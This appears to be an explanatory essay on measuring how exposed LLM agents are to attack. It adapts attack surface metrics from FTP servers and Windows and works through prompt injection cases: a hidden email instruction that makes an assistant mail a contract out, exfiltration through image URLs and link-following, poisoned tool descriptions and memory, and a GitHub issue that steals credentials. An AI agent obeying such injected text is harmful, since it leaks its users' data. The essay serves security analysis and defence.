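# Can attack surface metrics measure how exposed a language model agent is?

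## Agents, attacks through text, and what a measurement must do

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task step by step, reading text from several sources and acting through tools such as email, a file store, a web browser or a command line. Security engineers have established ways to quantify how open a computer system is to attack. They measure its attack surface (roughly, the parts of the system that an attacker can reach and use), estimate how long an intruder would need to break in, and rate each known flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They developed these measures for conventional software, where a flaw is usually a coding mistake that a patch removes. But a cleverly worded email can cause an agent to do harm even when its code contains no mistakes. Whether the older measures are still meaningful in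 that case depends partly on how agents work and partly on what a number must do to count as a measurement.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into six steps. The software first gives the model the user's request and a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's role. Some agents then look up related documents in a database. The model may write out reasoning about what to do next. It then produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, and the software runs that tool. Last, the software adds the tool's output to the running record and repeats the loop with the longer record as input, until the task is complete or the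 agent meets some stopping condition.

Before each step, the software turns that record into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how special markers show where the developer's instructions stop and where the user's request or a tool's output begins. The model's architecture does not keep these parts separate. Wang and colleagues sort the inputs by how far a developer can trust them. The system prompt and the user's request are trusted, tool outputs are untrusted, and retrieved documents and training data are in between. All of them influence the same model, and everything it reads while working is in the same record.

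Engineers have met this problem before. Telephone switches once took their control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a new system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or a date. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that no such fix is available for language models, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

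Developers train models to give more weight to some markers than to others, but a model may still go by a passage's phrasing instead of its marker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five markers (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which marker surrounded a passage. Because the wording was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The classifier gave passages of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, so the phrasing had outweighed the marker. This was a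 case study on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report a similar pattern in others.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

This weakness permits prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and the model follows that text as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the user's message, for instance to override the developer's system prompt. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text in something the agent will read for somebody else. In David C's example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview.

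Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and listed ways to deliver it. An attacker can plant the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it by email, or trick users into copying and pasting it. A short first injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. They compared letting such a system read untrusted text to running a stranger's code.

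Jailbreaking means trying to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, and the target is the developer's policy. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the requested action may be unremarkable, such as forwarding an email. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, treats jailbreaking as a different issue in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison worries that developers who confuse the two conclude that the problem is just embarrassing chatbot answers and ignore it. Usage is not settled. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of attacks, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction matters for measurement because a test of how often a model refuses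 dangerous questions gives little information about how often it follows instructions in a stranger's email.

### An email assistant with four tools

Consider an assistant that manages one person's correspondence. It has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | Who can write the text it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Reads the user's incoming email | Anyone who knows the address |
| Web | Fetches a web page | Whoever controls the page, or can post on it |
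| Files | Reads the user's documents | The user, and anyone whose document the user has saved |
| Send | Sends email from the user's account | The mail software, which returns a confirmation |

The user asks for a summary of the new mail. The model calls the inbox tool, and the software returns twelve messages and adds them to the record. One of them, from a stranger, looks like a routine enquiry but contains a passage in white letters on a white background. The passage reads as though the user had written it, and asks for the latest contract in the user's files to be sent to an outside address. If the model treats the passage as part of its task, it calls the file tool, then calls the send tool with the contract, and then writes an ordinary summary of the mail. The user sees only the summary.

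Every conventional part of the system worked as its programmers intended. The file tool had permission to open the contract, and the mail server accepted a message from the user's own account. The only failure was in how the model processed one paragraph, and it might not recur, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs.

Greshake and colleagues foresaw this kind of assistant in 2023, and added that an injected email could make it send copies of the injection to other people, as a computer worm does. Willison names the three conditions for the theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The assistant meets all three. Removing its send tool would still leave it a way to send data out, because its web tool can request a page whose address contains the stolen text.

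### Exposure, vulnerability, severity, threat and risk

People who discuss the security of such an assistant use five words that are easy to confuse. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives official definitions for most of them, but even these overlap. For example, one of its definitions of *vulnerability* is a security exposure.

NIST usually defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The assistant's main vulnerability is that its model does not reliably distinguish the text of an email from a user's request. A second is that the software sends messages without asking the user to confirm them.

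Severity is how bad a flaw is, regardless of how likely anyone is to exploit it. A flaw that lets a stranger obtain any file without a click from the user is more severe than one that lets a stranger garble a summary, even on a test machine that holds only dummy documents. The CVSS base score measures severity, and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) tells readers not to use it alone to assess risk.

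NIST defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. For the assistant, the main threat is people who send emails with hidden instructions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one such campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda. Each message held a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text meant to make the reader's AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. The web tool faces a similar threat. Another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the phishing campaign was. Reports like these show that a threat is real, but they can't be used to calculate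 the probability of an attack.

Exposure is the least settled of the five terms. NIST defines it both as the extent to which an organisation is subject to a risk and as the combination of a risk's likelihood and impact, which makes it almost another name for risk. For agents, it is more useful to define exposure narrowly, as how much harm an attacker could do through the channels open to them, and how easily. If the user limits the assistant to mail from known contacts, or takes away the file tool, its exposure falls, even though the model is as easy to deceive as before and attackers are as active. Vendors already reduce exposure this way. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated data theft by injection, and notes that the vendors usually responded by closing the route by which the data left. David C puts the upper limit on harm at whatever an attacker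 could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

NIST defines *risk* as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it occurs. If identical copies of the assistant were used in a law firm negotiating a takeover and in the home of a retired gardener, their vulnerability, severity and exposure would be the same. The law firm's risk would be higher, because it has more to lose and more people have a reason to attack it. Turning an exposure figure into a risk figure therefore requires information about attackers and owners that can't be obtained by inspecting the agent.

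### Scales, reliability and validity

Even a number that looks precise may support very little arithmetic. In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what can be done with their values, and three of his types matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* uses mineral hardness as an example. Diamond, at 10 on the Mohs scale, scratches corundum, at 9, but the gap in hardness between them is much bigger than the gap between corundum and topaz, at 8. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius are the same size, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether they are measured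 in metres or inches. Hand (1996) explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* that Stevens's principle was to use only statistics that remain valid after a change from one legitimate set of numbers to another.

The average of a set of security ratings depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels flaws Low, Medium, High or Critical. Suppose one version of the email assistant has a Low flaw and a Critical flaw, and another has two High flaws. If the labels are coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first version averages 2.5 and the second 3, so the second looks worse. If they are coded 1, 2, 3 and 10, which keeps the same order, the first averages 5.5 and looks worse. The number of emails an attacker has to send before one works doesn't have this problem, because forty attempts are twice as many as twenty.

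Velleman and Wilkinson objected to Stevens's scheme in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993). They argued that people who apply it overlook both the criticisms made when Stevens proposed it and decades of later work on data analysis. Their objection is a good reason not to ban averages of ranked data outright, since such averages are often informative, but it does not justify a ranking that reverses when someone recodes the labels.

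A measure is reliable if repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. A bathroom scale that shows 70, 74 and 67 kilograms within a minute is unreliable. With agents, two analysts may rate the same flaw differently, and the same test may give different results because the model's output varies. NIST's guide to risk assessment, reproduced in ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, recommends that organisations state their assumptions about threats and vulnerabilities explicitly, partly so that others can reproduce the result.

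A measurement is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid, and even an accurate scale is a poor guide to fitness. People defending a system most need predictive validity, which means that the score forecasts what they use it to forecast. Ye and colleagues provide a rare example for agents. They made 1,000 attempts to have an agent leak data and ranked them by how strongly the model's internal state had confused the injected text with text from a trusted source. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the least confusion and 70% of the time in the group with the most. The ranking strongly predicts what a model does with an injection once it has read one, but not how often criminals will attempt an injection. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers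 of a commercial model do not normally have.

Suppose a vendor gives the email assistant an exposure score of 7.4 out of 10. A reader can decide how much weight to give that score by asking four questions.

1. What quantity does the score stand for? It could be the severity of one flaw, the exposure of the whole assistant or the risk to a particular owner, and those can move in different directions.
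2. Do independent raters agree? If a second analyst with the same documents arrives at 5.1, the decimal place is decoration.
3. Does its arithmetic suit its scale? Sums, averages and multiplications need more than ranked categories underneath them.
4. Does it predict anything? Assistants with higher scores ought to fall to more attacks, or to lose more when they do, than assistants with lower ones.

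## How attack surface is measured in ordinary software

Attack surface is the established measure closest to exposure in the narrow sense, because an analyst can work it out from a system's design and settings without knowing who might attack it. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues observe in *Attack Surface Definitions* that security professionals have different ideas of what the term means. Two computer scientists, Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, gave it an exact definition and a formula, building on a rougher count that Michael Howard of Microsoft had made for Windows.

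### Howard's count for Windows

To tell whether a new release of a system is more secure than the last one, Howard counted features that attackers tend to use, such as open network connections, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone may alter. Counting the bugs found would miss those not yet found, and counting published security warnings would ignore how a particular machine is set up. Howard's original list had 17 such features, called "attack vectors". *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three more, all ways for a program to run scripts or downloaded components.

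A machine's Relative Attack Surface Quotient is the sum of the weights given to its features. An open socket, a connection point where a program is listening, counts 1.0. A service, a program that runs in the background, counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so a service that does both counts 2.1. Windows Server 2003 scored far lower than Windows NT 4.0 or Windows 2000. Switching on Microsoft's web server raised the score of Server 2003 only slightly but raised that of NT 4.0 sharply. These results fitted what people already believed about the different versions.

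The method was hard to use on software other than Windows, because the weights came from Howard's own knowledge of Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, they drew up fourteen attack vectors from published security bulletins but found no systematic way to weight them, so they counted them all equally. The sum also ignored how features work together. Howard and colleagues acknowledged that a socket counted the same whether the program behind it ran as an administrator or as an ordinary user, although the first is more dangerous.

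### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

Manadhata and Wing began by observing that many attacks require the attacker to send data into a system or get data out of it. The attack surface includes anything that lets an attacker do either. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) makes this definition precise with a model called an input/output automaton. The metric does not cover attacks that work in other ways, such as by timing a computation.

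An automaton of this type has states, some of which are starting states, and actions. It also has a list of permitted steps, each of which uses an action to move from one state to another. It has three kinds of actions. The outside world triggers input actions, the automaton produces output actions, and internal actions are invisible from outside. Two automata interact when they have an action with the same name. When one performs it as an output, the other performs it as an input at the same time, and data passes between them.

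The system under study is one automaton. Its environment consists of a user (who represents the attacker), a store of shared data such as files, and every other program the system interacts with. Three kinds of resource make up the attack surface.

The first is *methods*, the functions in the system's code. A method is a direct entry point if it receives data from the environment, for example by reading a password from the network or settings from a file. In the model, a direct entry point is an input action that matches an output action of the attacker, the data store or another program. A direct exit point does the reverse, sending data to the environment, for example by writing to a log. Methods further inside the system can be indirect entry points. If the function that receives a password passes it to a second function for checking, the second function is an indirect entry point, and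 so is any function that receives the password from it in turn.

Outsiders connect to the system through *channels*, such as network sockets. The model includes channels in the conditions that must hold before an entry or exit point can run.

*Untrusted data items* are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that an entry point reads or an exit point writes. An attacker can leave malicious data in a file for the system to read later, much as an attacker using indirect prompt injection leaves text on a web page.

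The attack surface is a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩. M contains every method that is an entry or exit point, C contains every channel, and I contains every untrusted data item. One system has a larger attack surface than another if its triple contains everything in the other's and at least one more item.

Manadhata and Wing prove that, of two otherwise similar systems, the one with the larger attack surface is open to more potential attacks. They define a potential attack as any possible sequence of actions that includes at least one of the system's inputs or outputs. They first show that every sequence possible with the smaller-surface system is also possible with the larger-surface one. The larger-surface system also has an extra method, and at least one possible sequence uses it, so the other system cannot reproduce that sequence.

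### From resources to numbers

Manadhata and Wing weight each resource by its damage potential-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker could do with it divided by the work of gaining the access needed to use it. They estimate both the harm and the work from attributes an analyst can look up. Without this weighting, a method that runs with full control of the machine would count the same as one that can do almost nothing.

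| Resource | Source of damage potential | Source of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The privilege it runs with | The access rights a caller needs |
| Channel | Its protocol | The access rights a user of it needs |
| Data item | Its type | The access rights a reader or writer needs |

Privilege stands for damage potential because an attacker who takes over a method gains its powers. On Unix, *root* is the most powerful account, so a method that runs as root has the highest damage potential. Protocol and type matter because they limit what an attacker can send. For instance, an attacker can put a program in a file but not in a Windows registry entry.

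The analyst ranks the possible values of each attribute and assigns them numbers in the same order. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, add that the numbers should reflect proportions. If an attacker can do three times as much damage with one privilege as with another, the first privilege's number should be three times as large. They accept that the exact choice of numbers is subjective.

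Finally, the analyst adds up the ratios for each kind of resource separately. If der(x) is the ratio for resource x, the measurement is

⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩

with the three sums running over all the methods, channels and data items in the attack surface.

Manadhata and Wing justify this by analogy with risk analysis, where the risk from a set of events is the sum of each event's probability times its consequence. Here the event is a successful attack through a resource, the consequence is the ratio, and the probability is the chance that the code behind the resource has an exploitable flaw. Because such flaws are hard to predict, Manadhata and Wing treat every method as if it had one and set every probability to 1, which leaves plain sums of the ratios.

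### Two FTP servers compared

In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, Manadhata, Wing and colleagues applied the metric to ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, two programs that let people upload and download files. Each has a little under 30,000 lines of C code.

To find the entry and exit points, they listed standard C functions that bring data in or send it out, then searched the code for methods that call them. They marked the places where each program changes its privilege or checks a user's password. Methods that run before the password check are open to everybody, while those that run after it require an account. They found channels and files by watching the programs run. They had no tool for tracing indirect entry and exit points, so the totals for both programs are too low.

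ProFTPD does part of its work under its own account, *proftpd*, which can access all the files on the server. The researchers ranked this account between root and an ordinary user's account. The table gives their counts, with the assigned numbers in brackets.

| Method runs as | Who can call it | Ratio | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root (5) | root (5) | 1.00 | 16 | 0 |
| root (5) | Users with an account (3) | 1.67 | 25 | 11 |
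| root (5) | Anyone (1) | 5.00 | 27 | 39 |
| proftpd (4) | Users with an account (3) | 1.33 | 10 | 0 |
| proftpd (4) | Anyone (1) | 4.00 | 29 | 0 |
| Ordinary user (3) | Users with an account (3) | 1.00 | 0 | 14 |
| Ordinary user (3) | Anyone (1) | 3.00 | 0 | 55 |
| **Total count** | | | **107** | **119** |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **322.0** | **392.3** |

The last row is the sum of each count multiplied by its ratio. The paper prints ProFTPD's sum as 321.9 in one place and 312.99 in another, but its counts give 322. Wu-FTPD scores higher mainly because more of its methods run as root and are open to anyone.

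Each program opens one network channel, with a ratio of 1. For files, the damage number is always 1, so the ratio depends only on the effort needed to gain access. The count includes each file twice, once for reading and once for writing. ProFTPD has 12 entries that only root can use (effort 5), 18 that require the proftpd account (effort 4) and 12 that are open to everyone (effort 1), so its score is 12/5 + 18/4 + 12 = 18.9. Wu-FTPD has 23 that only root can use, 12 that require a user account (effort 3) and 9 that are open to everyone, so its score is 17.6. Wu-FTPD has more entries than ProFTPD, 44 against 42, but a lower score because more of its entries require root access.

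The measurements are therefore ⟨322.0, 1, 18.9⟩ for ProFTPD and ⟨392.3, 1, 17.6⟩ for Wu-FTPD, and neither program is better on every count. Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the user. Someone more worried about intruders taking control of the machine should prefer ProFTPD, and someone more worried about the stored files should prefer Wu-FTPD. Reporting the numbers separately is sensible because nobody has a way to put methods and files on a common scale, which a single total would require.

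The comparison of methods is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the numbers 5, 4 and 3. Under these numbers, an intruder with root privilege can do only 1.67 times as much damage as one with an ordinary account, although root controls the whole machine. In 2007, Manadhata and colleagues kept the rankings but widened the gaps between levels. With a gap of 2 between privileges and 17 between access rights, Wu-FTPD still had the larger surface, 444.6 against 349.7. With a gap of 17 between privileges and 6 between access rights, ProFTPD had the larger one, 1,785.3 against 1,672.1.

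Less extreme values also reverse the ranking. If the access numbers stay as published and the privileges become 13, 8 and 3, so that root is a little over four times as damaging as an ordinary account, ProFTPD scores about 760 and Wu-FTPD about 734. Manadhata and colleagues recommend a medium gap of 3 to 14 between privileges, but their published numbers have a gap of 1. With gaps that small, they found, the number of entry and exit points determines the ranking, whatever the access numbers are.

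Other comparisons depended less on the numbers chosen. ProFTPD scored worse on files whatever the gaps between the numbers. The same report compared two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, and Courier had the larger method score for almost every choice of numbers because it had far more entry and exit points. The metric thus gives a stable ranking when one system plainly has more resources open to attackers, but when the counts are close, the ranking may depend on the analyst's opinion of how dangerous root is.

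### How the authors tested the metric

The 2006 comparison included a check against published vulnerability reports. Wu-FTPD had more reports in each of three databases: 1 to 0, 4 to 2, and 7 to 3. This agrees with the method scores, but with only two programs, the results would agree by chance half the time. The number of reports also depends on how many people looked for flaws.

For the 2007 report, the researchers sent a questionnaire to twenty experienced Linux administrators, most of whom worked at universities. Nearly all agreed that methods, channels and data are the right things to measure (95%, 95% and 85%). Fewer accepted the damage potential-effort ratio as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a resource, with 70% in favour and 20% against. Only 45% accepted a channel's protocol as a sign of damage potential, and only 45% accepted a data item's type. Those who objected said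 that the danger depends on the method that processes the incoming data, so a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. The survey can show which parts of the metric seem odd to practitioners, but the administrators had no outcomes to compare it with, so their answers can't establish that systems with higher scores suffer more attacks.

The same researchers also studied 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006, which yielded 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. They then used a regression to test whether the metric's attributes were related to Microsoft's severity ratings, which run from Low to Critical. Ratings were higher for flaws in methods with higher privilege and lower for flaws that required greater access rights, and both effects were statistically significant.

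These results support the choice of attributes, but less strongly than the statistics suggest. Microsoft based its ratings on the impact of a flaw and the difficulty of exploiting it, which are close to damage potential and effort. The regression therefore shows that two groups of experts weighed similar facts in a similar way. It also covers only known flaws and does not measure how often attackers used them. Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged that they had validated the steps of the method but not particular measurements, such as those of the FTP servers. They planned to compare measurements with real attacks.

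A later test looked at patches. Removing a vulnerability makes a system safer, so the attack surface measurement should fall when programmers apply a patch that does this. Manadhata and Wing report that it did fall for most of the vulnerability patches they examined in open source software such as Firefox and ProFTPD. This is better evidence than the survey, because patches are real changes to real systems. But some patches fix a vulnerability without changing the measurement. For example, a programmer might add a missing check on the length of an input while leaving the method's privilege and callers the same. The test also compares each program only with its own earlier version, so it gives little support to comparisons between rival products.

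### Does a larger surface mean more ways to attack?

The metric depends on three premises, the most basic of which is that a larger surface offers an attacker more ways in. The theorem about potential attacks shows only that a system with more openings permits more interactions with the outside world. Under its definition, a customer who logs in and downloads a file has carried out a potential attack, because the sequence includes an input and an output. A designer can reasonably limit all interactions, since nobody knows in advance which will be harmful, but this doesn't imply that a system with twice as many openings is twice as easy to attack.

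The theorem also applies only when one system has everything the other has and more. Two versions of the same program often meet this condition, because the new version adds features to the old one. The FTP servers do not meet it, since each scores worse than the other on something, so the proof does not support ranking them by their sums.

A more practical objection is that the metric doesn't measure how many flaws the code has. Suppose two servers have identical entry points, privileges and access rules, but one checks every input carefully and the other checks none. Their measurements are equal because the formula assumes a flaw in every method. Manadhata and Wing accept this. In their view, a larger measurement means that attackers can exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage, and good code and a small surface are complementary ways to reduce risk. This is persuasive,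 but it weakens the check against vulnerability reports. If a large surface does not imply many flaws, finding more flaws in Wu-FTPD does little to confirm that its surface is larger.

### Can access rights stand for effort?

The second premise is that an analyst can infer an attacker's effort from the access rights a resource requires. Two Windows worms cited by Manadhata and colleagues, Sasser and Zotob, offer some support. Sasser exploited a flaw in an interface that was open to everyone in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the same interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version. The Zotob case is similar. Both are anecdotes, chosen because they fit the premise, but they show how a change in access rights alone can stop an attack.

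Access rights, however, measure only the work of reaching a resource. An attacker who has reached it must still find a flaw and write something that exploits it, which might take an afternoon or a year. In the FTP comparison, every method that anyone can call has an effort of 1, whether it reads a single number or interprets a complicated command. The calculation also leaves out the attacker's skill, so the result is the same for a government agency as for a teenager with a downloaded tool.

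Manadhata and Wing deliberately left attackers out of their measurement, so it depends only on a system's design. Programmers can therefore use it while they are still writing the system, before anyone knows its flaws or who might attack it. But leaving attackers out also means that "effort" in the ratio is narrower than the word suggests.

The premise holds even less well for web applications. Many sites let any visitor open an account within a minute, so a page that requires a login is barely harder to reach than one that doesn't. Reusing the values 3 and 1 from the FTP servers would treat the login as tripling the effort. An analyst has to consider how people obtain access rights as well as which rights the software requires.

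### Do the contributions add up?

Finally, the metric assumes that the contributions of separate resources can be added. Manadhata and Wing describe a problem with this themselves. Suppose system A has 1,000 entry points with a ratio of 1 each, and system B has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. A has the larger measurement, but most people would consider it more secure. They respond that risk analysts already know that sums mislead when one event is far worse than the rest. They recommend their metric only for similar systems, in which they do not expect such extremes.

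This answer is weaker than it looks, because the ratios for the FTP servers' methods run from 1 to 5 only because the researchers chose numbers in that range. No method could have stood out as extreme, however dangerous it was. If one entry point would give an attacker control of the entire machine and another would reveal only the server's version number, the small range would hide how much they differ.

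Adding the numbers also requires more than a ranking. Manadhata and Wing say that comparing the sets of resources only orders systems, while they describe the triple of sums as a ratio scale. The sums do have a true zero, since a system with no openings scores zero. But saying that Wu-FTPD's methods expose 22% more than ProFTPD's is meaningful only if root is 5/3 as damaging as an ordinary account. Manadhata and Wing's sensitivity analysis shows that other defensible numbers change which server scores higher, as well as by how much.

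Even if every number were accurate, a sum would leave out how attackers combine resources. The metric improves on Howard's count by linking each method to its privilege, but it still adds the methods as though an attacker used them one at a time. An intruder may use a minor flaw to gain an ordinary account, then use a method open only to account holders to become root. Manadhata and Wing recognise that privilege gained in one step can give the access needed for the next, and offer this as a reason to consider damage and effort together. However, their ratio of damage to effort does not record which steps connect.

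The problem is more serious for a network than for a single program. A database behind a firewall may have dozens of entry points that an outsider can reach only by first taking over the web server in front of it. Adding the two machines' scores counts those entry points in full, even if the web server is very hard to break into. The total is also the same whether or not the machines are connected, although the connection is what puts the database in danger. To measure a network, an analyst has to follow the routes an attacker could take between machines. The effort of using a resource then depends on the route as well as on the resource's own access rights.

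## What the attack surface of an agent consists of

An agent has few limits like the wiring of a computer network, which restricts the machines an intruder can reach from the first one. The model can respond to anything in its context by calling any of its tools, so nearly any source of text could lead to nearly any action. Manadhata and Wing's terms all have counterparts in an agent, but an attacker's effort no longer depends on access rights.

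| Manadhata and Wing's term | Counterpart in an agent | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Text channel | The inbox, web pages, saved documents, the user's requests |
| Exit point | Tool call, or the reply to the user | Sending an email, requesting a web page |
| Channel | Connection that carries the text | The mail server, the web connection |
| Untrusted data item | Stored text that the model reads later | A document that somebody else wrote |
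| Damage potential | What the tools and their credentials can reach | The user's files and mail account |
| Effort | Work of writing text that the model will follow | Composing an email |

### How text gets in

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) defines an agent's attack surface as the set of channels through which an attacker can reach it, and calls each channel an entry point. It divides an agent's work into eight stages. Outside text enters when the software passes on the user's request, retrieves documents or returns a tool's result. It can also enter through the agent's memory and messages from other agents.

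*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the supply chain, meaning the tools and skills (packaged instructions for a task) that outsiders write and users install. Many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for other programs to offer them. The model reads each tool's description to decide when to use it, so whoever writes the description can put text in front of the model before the tool is used.

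Inspecting a skill's code may not reveal the danger. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill whose code emails whatever text the model supplies. The skill's written instructions tell the model to fill in a template in the harmless version and to copy in a password in the malicious one. Both versions have the same code and interface, so Manadhata and Wing's method would give them the same measurement.

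Memory resembles the indirect entry points of a conventional program, but the attack can take effect much later. Suppose the assistant could save notes for later sessions. A stranger's email might lead it to note that invoices should go to a new address, and the model would read that note weeks later, when the inbox held nothing hostile. An analyst who listed only the sources open in the later session would miss the email that let the attacker in.

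Researchers have tested these channels unevenly. Shahriar and colleagues found many benchmarks for attacks through user requests and tool results, but few for attacks through messages between agents. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 17 covered outside content that reaches the agent and only 2 covered the supply chain. An analyst who lists all of an agent's entry points may therefore have evidence about only a few of them.

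### How data gets out

An exit point in an agent is any action, such as sending an email, whose details the model chooses and an outsider can observe. Willison includes anything that makes a web request, even loading an image or showing the user a link to click, because the model can write stolen text into the address.

Developers have repeatedly misjudged which tools can send data out. Willison reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval, and that these emails could contain images from outside websites. Opening one could therefore send data to an attacker's server, even though the email itself stayed in the user's inbox.

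In a second case, Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, so an injected instruction could not make it visit an address with stolen text in it. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions to find the user's profile one letter at a time. Claude followed the links and revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. The attacker had prepared every address in advance, so an analyst who listed exits from the tool's stated rules would have missed this one.

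### What an attacker can reach, and at what effort

Chen and colleagues list nine "capability surfaces", the resources that an agent's actions may affect: files, the command line, the network, browser sessions, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, memory stores and physical devices. An attacker can reach several of them through one text channel. In their example, a developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent issues on the code-sharing site GitHub and update the documentation. One issue contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's own permissions, so each step is an ordinary local action, and the logs contain only tool calls that look legitimate.

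Privilege thus remains a reasonable guide to damage potential, but access rights are a poor guide to effort. Only the user's own software can call the assistant's send tool directly. On the scale from the FTP comparison, the tool scores 3 for privilege because it runs as an ordinary user and 3 for access rights because it requires an account, so its ratio is 1. But a stranger can trigger it by sending an email, which requires no account and scores 1 for access rights, so the ratio should be 3. The same correction applies to the assistant's other tools, because the model may read the stranger's email before choosing any of them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives companies a related warning that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised.

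The remaining effort is the work of writing text that the model will follow. The amount depends on the model, and researchers estimate it by attacking an agent many times and recording how often they succeed. Without such an estimate, every tool that an attacker can reach through the same inbox gets the same effort value, and the damage potential-effort ratio distinguishes these tools only by their damage potential.

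### Counting dangerous tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose measuring an agent's attack surface by the tools its model can call at a given step. They sort tools into three tiers by whether an action is reversible, whether outsiders can observe it and whether it transfers anything of value.

| Tier | Weight | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
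| Low | 0 | Reading, or changes only to the agent's own working state | Search, read, summarise |
| Medium | 1 | Reversible or limited changes to the user's data | Create a draft, move a file |
| High | 4 | Actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer value | Send an email, delete a file, transfer money |

They then define three measures. The *attack surface* is the number of Medium and High tools available. The *weighted attack surface* is the sum of the weights. *Unauthorised exposure* is the number of Medium and High tools available before the facts that would authorise their use are established. For the email tool, someone must have confirmed the recipient.

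With all 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's test collection available, the count is 26 (23 High and 3 Medium) and the weighted count is 95. They call their weights ordinal, yet the formula adds them. They explain the weight of 4 for a High tool as the smallest whole number that makes one High tool outweigh two Medium ones, but 3 would be enough. With a weight of 3 the total would be 72, and with 10 it would be 233. The exact weight therefore matters to anyone who compares totals, but it matters little to the defence they built, which uses the weights to choose between sequences of tools and has another setting that can compensate.

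Iyer and Babu tested several ways of limiting the tools available to an agent. In each attack, an email or file contained an instruction to use a dangerous tool. The first two measures below are averages per step, and unauthorised exposure is a total per task.

| Tools available | Count | Weighted count | Unauthorised exposure | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
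| Ten that best match the request's keywords | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Those usable in the current state | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
| Those needed next and already authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

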